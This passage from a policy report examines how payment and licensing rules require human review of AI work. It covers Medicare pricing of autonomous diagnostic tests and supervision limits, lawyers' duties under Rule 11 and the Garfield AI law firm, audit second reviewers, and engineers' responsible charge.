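Medicare pays $16.37, or 54%, more for the autonomous test than for the physician's reading, so removing the physician does not save it money. When the code was new, Medicare concluded that its usual pricing inputs, such as staff and camera time, left out the service's main cost, the software. It first let its regional contractors set the price, then set a national price for 2022 by borrowing the value of another eye-care code with no physician work, one for modifying a contact lens. The rate is therefore weak evidence of what the analysis costs to run, and it could stay the same for years while computing gets cheaper.

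Optos also says that a clinic generally cannot bill both codes for the same patient on the same day. Medicare does not require a physician to check the software's result for this test, and a clinic that wants such a check must pay for it itself.

Medicare generally covers a diagnostic test only if the practitioner treating the patient orders it. At federally qualified health centres, which serve areas short of medical care, Medicare pays by the visit, and a visit normally requires the patient to see a qualifying practitioner face to face. A centre therefore receives no visit payment when a patient comes in only for an autonomous test. It can receive no extra payment for a test that would earn a private practice $46.76.

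### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The American Medical Association, which owns the billing codes, classifies medical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous (Epstein Becker Green, *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine*). Assistive software detects something that may matter clinically, such as a suspicious area on a scan, and leaves the analysis to the physician. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data. For both, a physician or another qualified professional must interpret the output and report on it. Autonomous software reaches a clinical conclusion without that step.

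The autonomous class has three levels. At the first level, the software offers a conclusion, and a physician must act to put it into effect. At the second, the software starts the diagnosis or treatment but alerts the physician, who can override the software. At the third, the software goes ahead unless a physician steps in. Only the second and third levels could remove the reviewer's time from a treatment decision, and even then someone may have to watch the alerts.

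A class describes what the software does, and Medicare decides separately whether to pay for it. Services classed as augmentative can be expensive. One measures plaque in the coronary arteries from a CT scan, and the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) lists its base hospital payment as $950.50. A physician's interpretation adds little to that amount.

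Shumaker's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* reports that nurses object to the new codes because hospitals include nursing in the room charge, while the algorithm can be billed separately and earn revenue. Yet nurses must respond to its alerts and carry out its recommendations. If they are right, the price of autonomous AI will leave out some of the human work it still requires.

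### Supervision ratios

Some payment rules limit how many cases one physician may oversee at a time. In anaesthesia, Medicare pays a physician for "medical direction" of up to four concurrent cases, while a nurse anaesthetist or another qualified person stays with each patient. The physician must examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthesia plan, take part in its most demanding stages, check on the patient frequently and remain available for emergencies.

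If a physician costs $200 an hour, a one-hour case costs $200 in physician time when the physician handles it alone and $50 when the physician directs four such cases at once, excluding other staff. Better monitoring software cannot reduce that cost below $50 while the limit remains four cases at once.

Medicare enforces the limit through the fee. Anaesthesia has its own formula, which adds base units for the difficulty of the procedure to one unit for every 15 minutes, then multiplies the total by a conversion factor. *Final CY 2026 Revisions to Payment Policies* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the 2026 factor as $20.4976. A two-hour operation with 5 base units has 13 units, so Medicare pays $266.47. A physician who directs the case receives half that fee, or $532.94 for directing four such cases at once.

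A physician who takes on a fifth case no longer qualifies for medical direction. Medicare then pays three units per case, or four if the physician was present when the patient was anesthetized. The total for all five cases falls to between $307 and $410. These rules don't forbid a physician from overseeing a fifth patient, but one who could do so safely with the help of AI would lose at least 23% of this income.

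### Supervision by video

Other services require "direct supervision", which means a physician must be immediately available while someone else treats the patient. The physician used to have to be in the same office suite. Medicare temporarily accepted live video during the pandemic, and from 2026 it permanently accepts video, but not audio alone, for most services, with exceptions for many surgical procedures. The American College of Cardiology includes cardiac rehabilitation among the services affected.

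If a physician who costs $200 an hour does nothing but supervise a clinic that treats four patients an hour, supervision costs $50 per patient. The same physician could cover three such clinics by video, which would reduce the cost to $16.67 per patient. Physicians usually do other work while they are available, so the true cost is lower in both cases. The saving is limited because a physician who covers too many sites is no longer immediately available at each of them.

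"General supervision" costs even less. The physician directs the service overall but does not have to be available in person or on screen during it. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says in its announcement of the 2027 fee rule that it will pay for health and well-being coaching on these terms. The cost follows much the same pattern as the cost of per-system oversight. But none of these supervision rules makes software eligible to replace the supervised person. Participants in PHTI's workshop considered adapting supervisory codes so that clinicians could bill for overseeing AI recommendations, but noted that the same limits on clinicians' time would apply.

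### Paying for labour that nobody uses

Medicare can also make the opposite mistake and keep paying for physician time that AI has made unnecessary. Take the earlier hypothetical case that costs $50 by hand and $10.50 with AI and a 3-minute review. If Medicare's payment still reflects 15 minutes of work, the practice keeps the $39.50 difference and Medicare saves nothing. If the physician uses the saved time to see more patients, total spending rises. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes this as an open problem for the agency that runs Medicare. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Mehmet Oz, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term before it lowers them.

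Medicare's first general correction cut work units by 2.5% for many services in 2026. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, explains that the agency added up five years of the productivity adjustment in its index of medical practice costs. Medicare exempted time-based codes (including office visits, care management and behavioural health), telehealth services and codes new in 2026. The cut falls mainly on surgery, radiology and pathology, and Medicare will apply an adjustment every three years (Optometry Times, 2025).

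This is slow compared with how quickly AI could change the underlying work. If every adjustment were 2.5%, work units would take about 80 years to fall by half. The cut is also the same whether AI has transformed a service or not affected it at all, so some physicians will lose income without saving any time.

Some payment cuts are larger, but they have several causes. Medicare's rate for a common cataract operation fell 11% in 2026, from $521.75 to $462.94. The American Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgery attributes the drop to both the efficiency cut and lower overhead units.

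### Paying for the software

In July, Medicare proposed a separate category for hospital outpatient care called Software as a Medical Service, according to Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith. Medicare normally groups outpatient services by clinical similarity and use of resources, and pays one rate per group. The agency concluded that this system suits "services relying on material resources" but not algorithms, whose costs barely rise with use. Some hospitals also buy the software by subscription while others pay a fee for each use, which makes the cost per patient hard to establish.

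The proposal listed 36 billing codes. It would move 21 of them into groups for new technology at about their 2026 rates, and give the category its own label so that the agency could track claims. Ten codes for analyses of laboratory tests would move from the laboratory fee schedule. The agency also asked whether to discount the payment when one claim includes several such codes, because a hospital could run many programs on the same scan at little extra cost.

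Medicare recognised the category for payment in a November rule, as Bettelheim reports, but it is still working out what the services are worth. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, had called the July plan a "structured holding pen" for that reason. Separate payment helps hospitals afford the software, but if the billing code includes a physician's report, Medicare does not pay for a result that nobody has interpreted. For those codes, it pays for the software in addition to the physician.

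### Paying for results

The agency's roadmap for clinical AI, published in November 2026, goes further. According to Bettelheim, it proposes payment by outcome for AI-enabled screening, prevention, lifestyle coaching and management of chronic disease. Autonomy would begin with lower-risk uses and increase as evidence accumulates. The roadmap's "better than today" standard compares AI with the care patients now receive, including its delays and avoidable errors. That comparison is undemanding for high blood pressure, since fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control, according to figures that PHTI cites. The roadmap is a statement of direction and does not itself create a payment.

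ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that began in July 2026, already pays partly by outcome. Medicare pays half in advance and withholds the rest until it sees the patient's results. PHTI reports that more than 150 organisations take part, treating heart and metabolic conditions, musculoskeletal problems and behavioural health. The programme will add chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation in 2027 (Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, calls it a "technology-based payment experiment").

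ACCESS pays rates low enough to encourage the use of AI, though it does not require it. Suppose a programme pays $300 a year per patient and a physician reviews every change of dose for $10. Twenty changes would use up two thirds of the money. If the physician instead sets limits once and software adjusts the dose within them, almost all of the money remains. Under fee-for-service, the clinic might have billed for some of those reviews. Under ACCESS, each review only adds to the operator's costs, so the operator has a reason to do no more reviews than safety and state licensing law require.

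The programme suits new companies better than existing clinics because participants cannot collect other Medicare payments for the patients they enrol. It also needs an outcome that one organisation can measure and plausibly take credit for, such as blood pressure. General primary care often lacks such an outcome because patients have several illnesses and several doctors.

Congress could authorise payment more directly. A 2025 Senate bill, described in Medical Economics' *New Senate bill would create Medicare payment pathway for AI-enabled devices*, would set up predictable payment for FDA-cleared AI devices, whether or not a physician interprets their output. A discussion draft that Senator Bill Cassidy released in October 2026 would have Medicare test payment for AI that performs a clinical function without a physician.

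## Why must a lawyer stand behind legal work?

Two kinds of rule keep lawyers involved in legal work. Bans on unauthorised practice limit who may advise or represent other people, and procedural rules make whoever signs a court filing responsible for its contents. A chatbot's advice to a tenant about an eviction may violate the ban even if the chatbot files nothing. A tenant who files the chatbot's draft in their own case doesn't violate the ban, but is responsible for the draft's contents. Payment rules do little to keep lawyers involved, because no public insurer sets the price of most legal work.

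### Acting for others and acting for oneself

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people or give them legal advice. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) argues that requiring lawyers to oversee AI services raises their cost and limits how many people they can serve. Many providers call their products "legal information" or "self-help" in their terms of service, although the products in effect give advice.

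England restricts much less. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may carry out a short list of activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. General legal advice is not on the list, so a company may sell AI advice about a contract or an unpaid bill without employing a lawyer.

Rinehart asks what good a superintelligent lawyer would be if a human lawyer still has to file the motion. In US federal court, that requirement applies to people who have lawyers and generally to companies, even those with only one owner. An individual without a lawyer may write a motion with AI, sign it and file it.

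Amir and colleagues give the example of Joe, who wants an airline to refund a cancelled $50 flight. A lawyer would cost $500, so Joe has little reason to sue. AI help at $10 would make the claim worth bringing, unless a court might penalise Joe for the software's mistakes, which he lacks the training to spot. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, a 2024 Missouri appeal, the court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 after he filed a brief with invented citations. Even a 1% chance of such an order would cost Joe $100 on average, twice the price of his ticket.

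### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal trial courts, requires a signature on every pleading, written motion and other paper. A lawyer signs for a client, and a person without a lawyer signs personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the party promptly corrects the omission.

Whoever presents the paper certifies, based on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. A court may sanction a lawyer who breaks the rule, and normally holds the law firm responsible too.

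Unlike the federal limit on cervical smears, Rule 11 sets no minimum time for the lawyer's inquiry, so a reasonable inquiry could become shorter as research tools become more reliable. But the lawyer has to decide how far to trust the tool, and may learn that the decision was wrong only when the judge finds the error.

### What a lawyer must check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the association's model conduct rules to generative AI (GAI). The opinion does not bind courts, but most states base their conduct rules on the association's. The opinion's central point on checking is that the right amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company, 2026).

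The opinion allows a lawyer to rely on AI summaries of a large set of contracts without reading every contract, provided the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. Before submitting each court filing, however, the lawyer must check the analysis and citations and correct any misstatement of law or fact, misleading argument or failure to mention a controlling case. Finding an omitted case can take the longest, because checking the cases already in the draft won't reveal it. The opinion also requires law firm managers to set clear policies on the use of AI.

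Later guidance has mostly repeated the duty in firmer terms. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule under which filers must verify in their filings that the legal authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a special certification for AI but decided against it. In England, an immigration tribunal warned in *Munir* (2026) that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly will probably be referred to their regulator, according to Slaughter and May's summary of the ruling.

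Opinion 512 also limits what lawyers may charge. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent instructing the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours it saved. If a motion that used to take five hours at $300 an hour now takes 15 minutes to set up and two hours to review, the bill falls from $1,500 to $675, and the client gets the whole saving. A flat fee would let the lawyer keep some of it, but charging the same flat fee for much faster work may be unreasonable under the opinion.

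LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion's acceptance of AI but argues that it "misfires" on fees. A lawyer without enough other clients to fill the time saved loses income by working faster, so has less reason to adopt AI.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions or misquote real ones. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a database of rulings on such errors. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December.

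The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. Part of the latest drop may disappear, because some rulings seem to enter the database late. The total grew by about 1,640 cases between mid-December and late November, but only 1,390 of those are from the 2026 quarters.

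Of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's October analysis, 885 concerned people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of those 587, 116 recorded a professional sanction. A payment appeared in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. The database cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound or how many errors went unnoticed. Charlotin does not consider the number of cases large. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases by October.

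### *United States v. Farris*

John Farris had a court-appointed lawyer for his appeal in a federal criminal case from Kentucky. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* explains that the lawyer told a staff member to upload court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, and have it write first drafts of the briefs. The lawyer had only recently adopted the program and did not check its output properly. The main brief, which he filed in October 2025, contained inaccurate quotations and misdescribed what earlier cases had decided. EDRM's *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?* reports that he prepared the reply brief the same way and told the court he was unfamiliar with the program.

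In *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided on 3 April, the Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay him for his work on the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). He also faced possible discipline. The court appointed a new lawyer and restarted the briefing more than five months after the first brief.

Rule 11 does not cover criminal appeals, so the court considered the lawyer's duties under a model conduct rule on supervising assistants who are not lawyers. It also warned that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites found that specialist legal research tools gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools should do better, but a lawyer cannot assume that a product is safe just because a legal publisher sells it.

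### How much checking is worthwhile?

Rule 11 and the conduct rules affect review time mainly by making errors more expensive for the lawyer. Suppose a lawyer who costs $300 an hour spends four minutes checking each of a brief's 30 citations. The check takes two hours and costs $600. If the AI gets one citation in 100 wrong, the brief has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. If every brief with an error led to the median payment of $3,000, the expected penalty would be about $780, which is more than the cost of the check.

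At one error in 1,000 citations, the expected penalty falls to about $90. A lawyer who worried only about a $3,000 fine would skip the check, but lawyers can lose much more. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. If lost clients and fees brought the total loss to $50,000, the check would be worthwhile even at that error rate.

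These estimates assume that a court notices every error, that the check catches them all, and that four minutes is enough time, which depends on the kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but must read the relevant passage to know whether it supports the argument. Better AI could therefore produce fewer errors without making each check any shorter. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tools save.

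A lawyer who fails to check a brief breaks the rules even when time is short. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which the judge found three lawyers in breach over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, a local lawyer who said he had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility anyway and was not fined.

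### How closely must a lawyer supervise?

Lawyers in England were unsure for six months whether they could delegate litigation at all. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys had sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart over unpaid fees. Another firm issued the claim online, and a man without a practising certificate signed the particulars of claim, the document that sets out the case (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

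In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised people could not conduct litigation, even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm this caused, because ordinary delegation in law firms might have been a criminal offence. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 31 March 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised lawyer, who must remain responsible for those tasks and provide proper direction, management, supervision and control.

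Suppose a claim takes an hour of a paralegal's time at £60 an hour and six minutes of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour, for a total of £80. If the solicitor had to do the paralegal's work as well, the claim would cost up to £220.

The right amount of supervision depends on the circumstances, and LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal left the details to regulators. Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* advises that supervision must be "real, proportionate, and evidenced", and warns that inadequate supervision can still lead to criminal liability. A firm may therefore not need a solicitor to read every routine document, but it does need records of how it supervises the work. The case concerned human staff, but the same approach would suit software well, because a solicitor could check a routine reminder less closely than a disputed claim.

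### Garfield

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, its first law firm to provide services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

The SRA took eight months to approve Garfield, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. It asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software may not propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

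A client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract to Garfield. The software checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a reminder or a letter before action, which formally warns the debtor of a claim. The client confirms the facts before the letter goes out. If the debtor does not pay, Garfield can prepare the claim, respond to a defence and assemble the documents for trial.

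At launch, Garfield's founder, Philip Young, personally checked every document. He planned to switch to risk-based sampling once he was confident in the results, and the Law Gazette observed that he could not keep checking everything if the service became popular. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that, after the High Court's Mazur ruling, a solicitor was still checking each document before it went out. Young argued that the ruling did not affect Garfield because software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation.

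He also pointed out that letters sent before a claim are not part of conducting litigation, and that 70% to 80% of them lead to payment or another resolution. So in most of Garfield's cases, the Act does not require a solicitor at any stage. The firm checks those letters because its solicitors are responsible for them, and a careful firm might check them anyway.

Xero's *Garfield* (2026), a listing for the service, prices a reminder at £2 and a letter before action at £7.50, before tax. At £225 an hour, £7.50 pays for two minutes of a lawyer's time and £2 for 32 seconds. These prices cover very little review of each document, so Garfield has a strong reason to move to reviewing only a sample.

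By mid-2026 clients had started more than 600 claims on Garfield's platform, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. In May 2026 a freelance consultant used Garfield to win £7,000 at a contested trial. Garfield prepared the claim, four witness statements and the trial documents. A barrister argued the case, although the client could have chosen to speak for herself.

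### The cost of a small debt claim

The Lawyer Portal (2026) lists typical lawyers' fees for a claim of about this size. The letters cost between £225 and £750, and the claim form and particulars cost about £2,500 if the debtor disputes the debt. Garfield charged about £400 for its work on the consultant's case.

| Item | Traditional lawyer | Garfield |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the case | £2,725 to £3,250 | about £400 |
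| Court fee to issue the claim | £455 | £455 |
| Court fee for the hearing | £345 | £345 |
| Total | £3,525 to £4,050 | about £1,200 |

The traditional figures leave out negotiation and witness statements, so the real gap is probably wider. Neither column includes barristers' fees. Garfield reduces the cost of preparation by at least 85% but the total by only about two thirds, because the court charges £800 either way.

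Solicitor review doesn't have to add much to the total cost. JustClaim's *Simple, transparent pricing* advertises solicitor review of its court documents within a flat fee of £39 to £99. The highest price is less than a quarter of the court's £455 fee for issuing a claim of this size.

A cheaper document can be worse. For a television programme in 2025, a trainee solicitor and the AI system Garfield each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 with tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which was which, preferred the trainee's papers because they contained more information. The builder said he would choose the AI because of the price. One comparison cannot show how often the extra information would change the result.

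### Utah, Arizona and New York

Some American reforms loosen the rules on who may provide legal services or own the firms that provide them. Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in 2020, separate from the state's medical AI pilot, and later extended it to August 2027. With the court's approval, firms in the sandbox may offer legal help from nonlawyers or software. The court's innovation office assesses the risk of each service and monitors the results, so some services can operate without a lawyer approving each case.

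Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms in 2021. A technology company can now own a law firm there if it obtains a licence and appoints a compliance lawyer. More than 100 firms with non-lawyer owners, known as alternative business structures, had licences by 2025. The reform makes it easier to raise money for AI, but it does not let software practise law. Lawyers still answer for the firm's legal work, so the cost of reviewing each case stays much the same.

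In New York, the non-profit Upsolve wants to train people who are not lawyers to give defendants in debt cases free advice on completing a one-page answer form, which the defendants would sign themselves. Upsolve sued in 2022, arguing that the state's ban on unauthorised practice violated its right to free speech, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the ban against the programme. In September 2025 an appeals court cancelled that order and returned the case to the trial court. It held that the ban regulates speech without targeting its content, which makes the ban easier to defend. A victory for Upsolve would allow trained volunteers to advise without a lawyer's approval, but it would not necessarily allow chatbots to do so.

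## Who must sign audits, engineering drawings and financial decisions?

Accounting, engineering and finance also reserve some acts for qualified people, but the amount of work behind one signature varies widely. An audit opinion covers a company's accounts for a year, whereas a brokerage manager may have to approve a single advertisement. Trading software places share orders without anyone approving each one.

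| Act | Who approves it | What that person must have done | Cost rises with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit opinion | A licensed accountant or accounting firm | Supervised the audit and judged the evidence | Number of audits |
| Certifying a listed company's accounts | The chief executive and the finance chief | Read the report and evaluated the controls behind it | Number of reports |
| Engineering drawing | A licensed engineer | Directed the design work | Number of projects |
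| Broker's advertisement | A registered principal | Reviewed it before use | Number of advertisements |
| Algorithmic share order | Nobody | Nothing for each order, but the firm must set risk controls | Number of trading systems |
| Property valuation for a mortgage | A state-licensed or certified appraiser | Taken responsibility for the whole analysis | Number of properties |

### Audit opinions

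A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present its finances. US states allow only licensed accountants and their firms to issue that opinion. To audit a listed company, a firm must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for such audits.

In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Focused Accounting Is Hindered by State CPA Licensing Laws* (2026), the accounting professor Jack Castonguay imagines a firm that trains an AI engineer in American accounting rules. The engineer could become an expert but could not sign an audit opinion without the right college courses. New York requires 33 credit hours in accounting and 36 in business, together more than half of a normal four-year degree. Thirty-one states now license accountants after 120 credit hours of college instead of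 150, which should make it cheaper to qualify to sign. Castonguay objects that many states kept the same accounting and business requirements, so students have even less room for courses in AI.

One partner, the engagement partner, leads and is responsible for each audit. The PCAOB's supervision standard lets that partner delegate work and adjust the amount of supervision to the risks, the task and the skill of whoever does it. The standard sets no minimum number of hours. For private companies, *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 146*, from the American accountants' professional body (AICPA), sets out the engagement partner's responsibility for quality.

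### The second reviewer

For audits under PCAOB rules, *AS 1220* requires approval from a second senior auditor. This reviewer must know enough to lead the audit and must be independent of the client. A reviewer from the firm doing the audit must be a partner or hold an equivalent position. Someone who led either of the company's previous two audits normally cannot do the review, because they might be checking their own earlier judgments.

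The reviewer talks to the engagement partner and the team and reads their documentation. The review covers the team's main judgments, such as how large an error must be to matter to investors, where the risk of fraud is greatest and what to do about the mistakes the team found. The reviewer also reads the accounts and the audit report. The reviewer may approve the report only if, after a careful review, they know of no significant deficiency in the audit, such as insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion. The firm may not let the client use the report until the reviewer approves it.

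The same rule applies when an auditor reviews a company's interim accounts. A company with an annual audit and three quarterly reviews therefore needs four approvals a year from the second reviewer. The standard does not mention software, so the reviewer could probably use it to search the files, but a qualified person must still evaluate the judgments.

Suppose an audit takes 2,000 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, 150 hours of the engagement partner's time at $400 and 40 hours of the second reviewer's time at the same rate. The total is $376,000. If software did all the staff work at no cost, the partner and reviewer would still cost $76,000, about a fifth of the original total. For a company with a million transactions a year, that is 7.6 cents per transaction.

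A careful firm would probably spend much of the $76,000 even without the standard. A failed audit can lead to large lawsuits and the loss of other clients, so the firm has good reason to pay experienced people to supervise the work and challenge its conclusions. The standard is more likely to add cost on small, simple audits, where a firm might otherwise skip the second reviewer.

Audit firms also have firm-wide duties. The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* requires a system for performing audits consistently and issuing accurate, independent reports. The cost of this system depends more on the firm than on the number of audits, so a large firm can spread it over more audits. The PCAOB originally set the standard to take effect in December 2025. Related changes to the second reviewer's duties take effect on 15 December 2026.

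### When software reads every transaction

Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of transactions because people could not read them all. Software can examine every entry in a company's books and flag unusual ones, such as payments just below an approval limit. The PCAOB changed its standards on audit evidence to address this kind of analysis. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' 2026 accounts will be the first affected.

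Under the changes, an auditor who uses criteria to pick out items for further investigation must consider whether those items point to a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls or a risk that the auditor had missed. Nobody has to read every transaction, but a firm cannot run the software, receive a list of, say, 5,000 unusual payments and sign the opinion without that investigation. The auditor must also assess whether electronic information that the company received from outside and passed on is reliable.

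If the software flags 0.5% of a million transactions, the team has 5,000 items to investigate. At six minutes each and $150 an hour, the investigation costs $75,000, about as much as the two senior auditors in the example. Software that flags only 0.05% without missing more errors would cut that to $7,500. Better AI can therefore reduce the time spent investigating flagged items, but it does little to reduce the time the two senior auditors spend on difficult judgments.

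### Executives' certification of accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, also requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification for each annual and quarterly report. Under section 302, they state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's disclosure controls and confirm that they have evaluated them.

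Section 906 adds a separate certification with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the requirements can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the violation is wilful, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

Neither executive needs an accounting licence, because the law requires signatures from whoever holds their positions. They cannot personally check thousands of entries, so many companies first ask lower managers to certify their own parts of the accounts. This adds to the human time needed for the two signatures.

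The cost of certification rises with the number of reports. A company could use AI to close its books every day instead of every month without needing more certifications. But if AI replaces the clerks who used to post entries, the executives need evidence that the controls over the AI work. Testing those controls resembles per-system oversight, and a company that wants accurate figures for its own decisions would do much of it anyway.

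### Accounting work that needs no licence

Most accounting is not auditing, and US businesses can generally keep their books, pay invoices and prepare internal reports without a licensed accountant. Taxpayers sign their own tax returns, with or without professional help. A paid preparer must also sign, but federal law does not require preparers to hold a professional licence, and only a few states have their own rules for them. Taxpayers who use software can file without a preparer. Much of the accounting industry could therefore be fully automated despite the cost floor for audits.

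India shows the same division. The Companies Act 2013 requires companies to appoint a chartered accountant, or a firm of chartered accountants, as auditor, and a chartered accountant must sign the audit report. Ravindran and colleagues describe Indian tools for routine bookkeeping that read invoices, match bank records, classify entries and fill in sales tax returns, leaving the accountant mainly to check the result. The only figures they found for the time saved came from the companies that sell the tools. They expect cheap AI to spread quickly in bookkeeping because the work does not need the most advanced models.

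### The engineer's seal

A licensed engineer seals a drawing with a stamp that carries the engineer's name and licence number. The seal shows that the engineer takes responsibility for the design. Building authorities generally refuse plans for a bridge or a large building without a seal, and state law limits which designs an engineer may seal.

The limit depends on responsible charge. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which many states follow, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. An engineer may not seal plans that someone else prepared without that control and supervision, even if the plans are correct.

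According to an ethics course from North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026), engineers in the state must have full professional knowledge of the work they certify. They must also have the authority to change or reject that work, and use this authority throughout its development. A rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature gives "supervision", "responsible charge" and "direction and control" a single definition, beginning with the words "direct, personal".

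This requirement is stricter than those for most of the medical and legal signatures described earlier. A physician can approve a renewal that software prepared from start to finish, and a lawyer can file a brief after checking an AI draft carefully, but an engineer who only looks at the finished drawing may not have done enough to seal it.

Suppose a design used to take an engineer 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000. If AI now does the drafting and the engineer spends two hours on a final check, the engineer's time costs $300. If responsible charge means two hours setting requirements, two hours on decisions along the way and four hours on a thorough final review, it costs $1,200. The maximum saving falls from 95% to 80% because the rule requires the engineer to take part in the design as well as sign it at the end.

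An engineer seals only the design that the client will build, so AI can produce a thousand alternatives without increasing the number of seals. The engineer still has to understand why the software selected that design. Many designs need no seal because most states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer. Cars and phones, for example, are usually sold without a sealed design.

### An ethics opinion on AI-assisted design

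*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, considers the case of "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer who had to write a report on groundwater pollution at a site and draw up plans for changes to its infrastructure. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used one AI program to draft the report and another, which was new to the market, to draft the plans.

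Engineer A checked the report thoroughly against professional journals but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The society's ethics board found that Engineer A had kept the report under proper direction and control, but criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's confidential information to an open AI service without permission and for failing to cite technical sources. It also found that Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge of the plans and had acted unethically by sealing them. The board held that technical work by AI needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". It said Engineer A had to tell the client about the AI only if the contract required it.

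The opinion quotes the society's own definition, under which reviewing documents after their preparation "without involvement in the design and development process" is not responsible charge. A strict reading would bar engineers from sealing any design that AI had produced alone, however carefully they checked it. But the board also compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. An engineer who works this way could probably let AI do nearly all the drafting.

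The opinion is guidance from a professional society, and state licensing boards make the binding decisions. The society accepted computer-aided design on similar terms about 35 years ago, allowing engineers to seal computer-drafted documents prepared by them or under their direction. That precedent suggests engineers can adopt a new tool quickly without changing the rule on who is responsible.

The National Society of Professional Engineers also argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would require qualified people to spend time on building the systems as well as using them. The society represents licensed engineers, who would benefit from greater demand for their services.

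### The drone-mapping case

Michael Jones, who ran a one-man photography business in North Carolina, learned that a licensing law can apply even when software does most of the work. His drone took overlapping photographs of land, which software could combine into a single image accurate enough for measurements. Jones had no surveyor's licence, but he advertised such maps to construction companies, which could use them to track changes in height and estimate the volume of a gravel pile.

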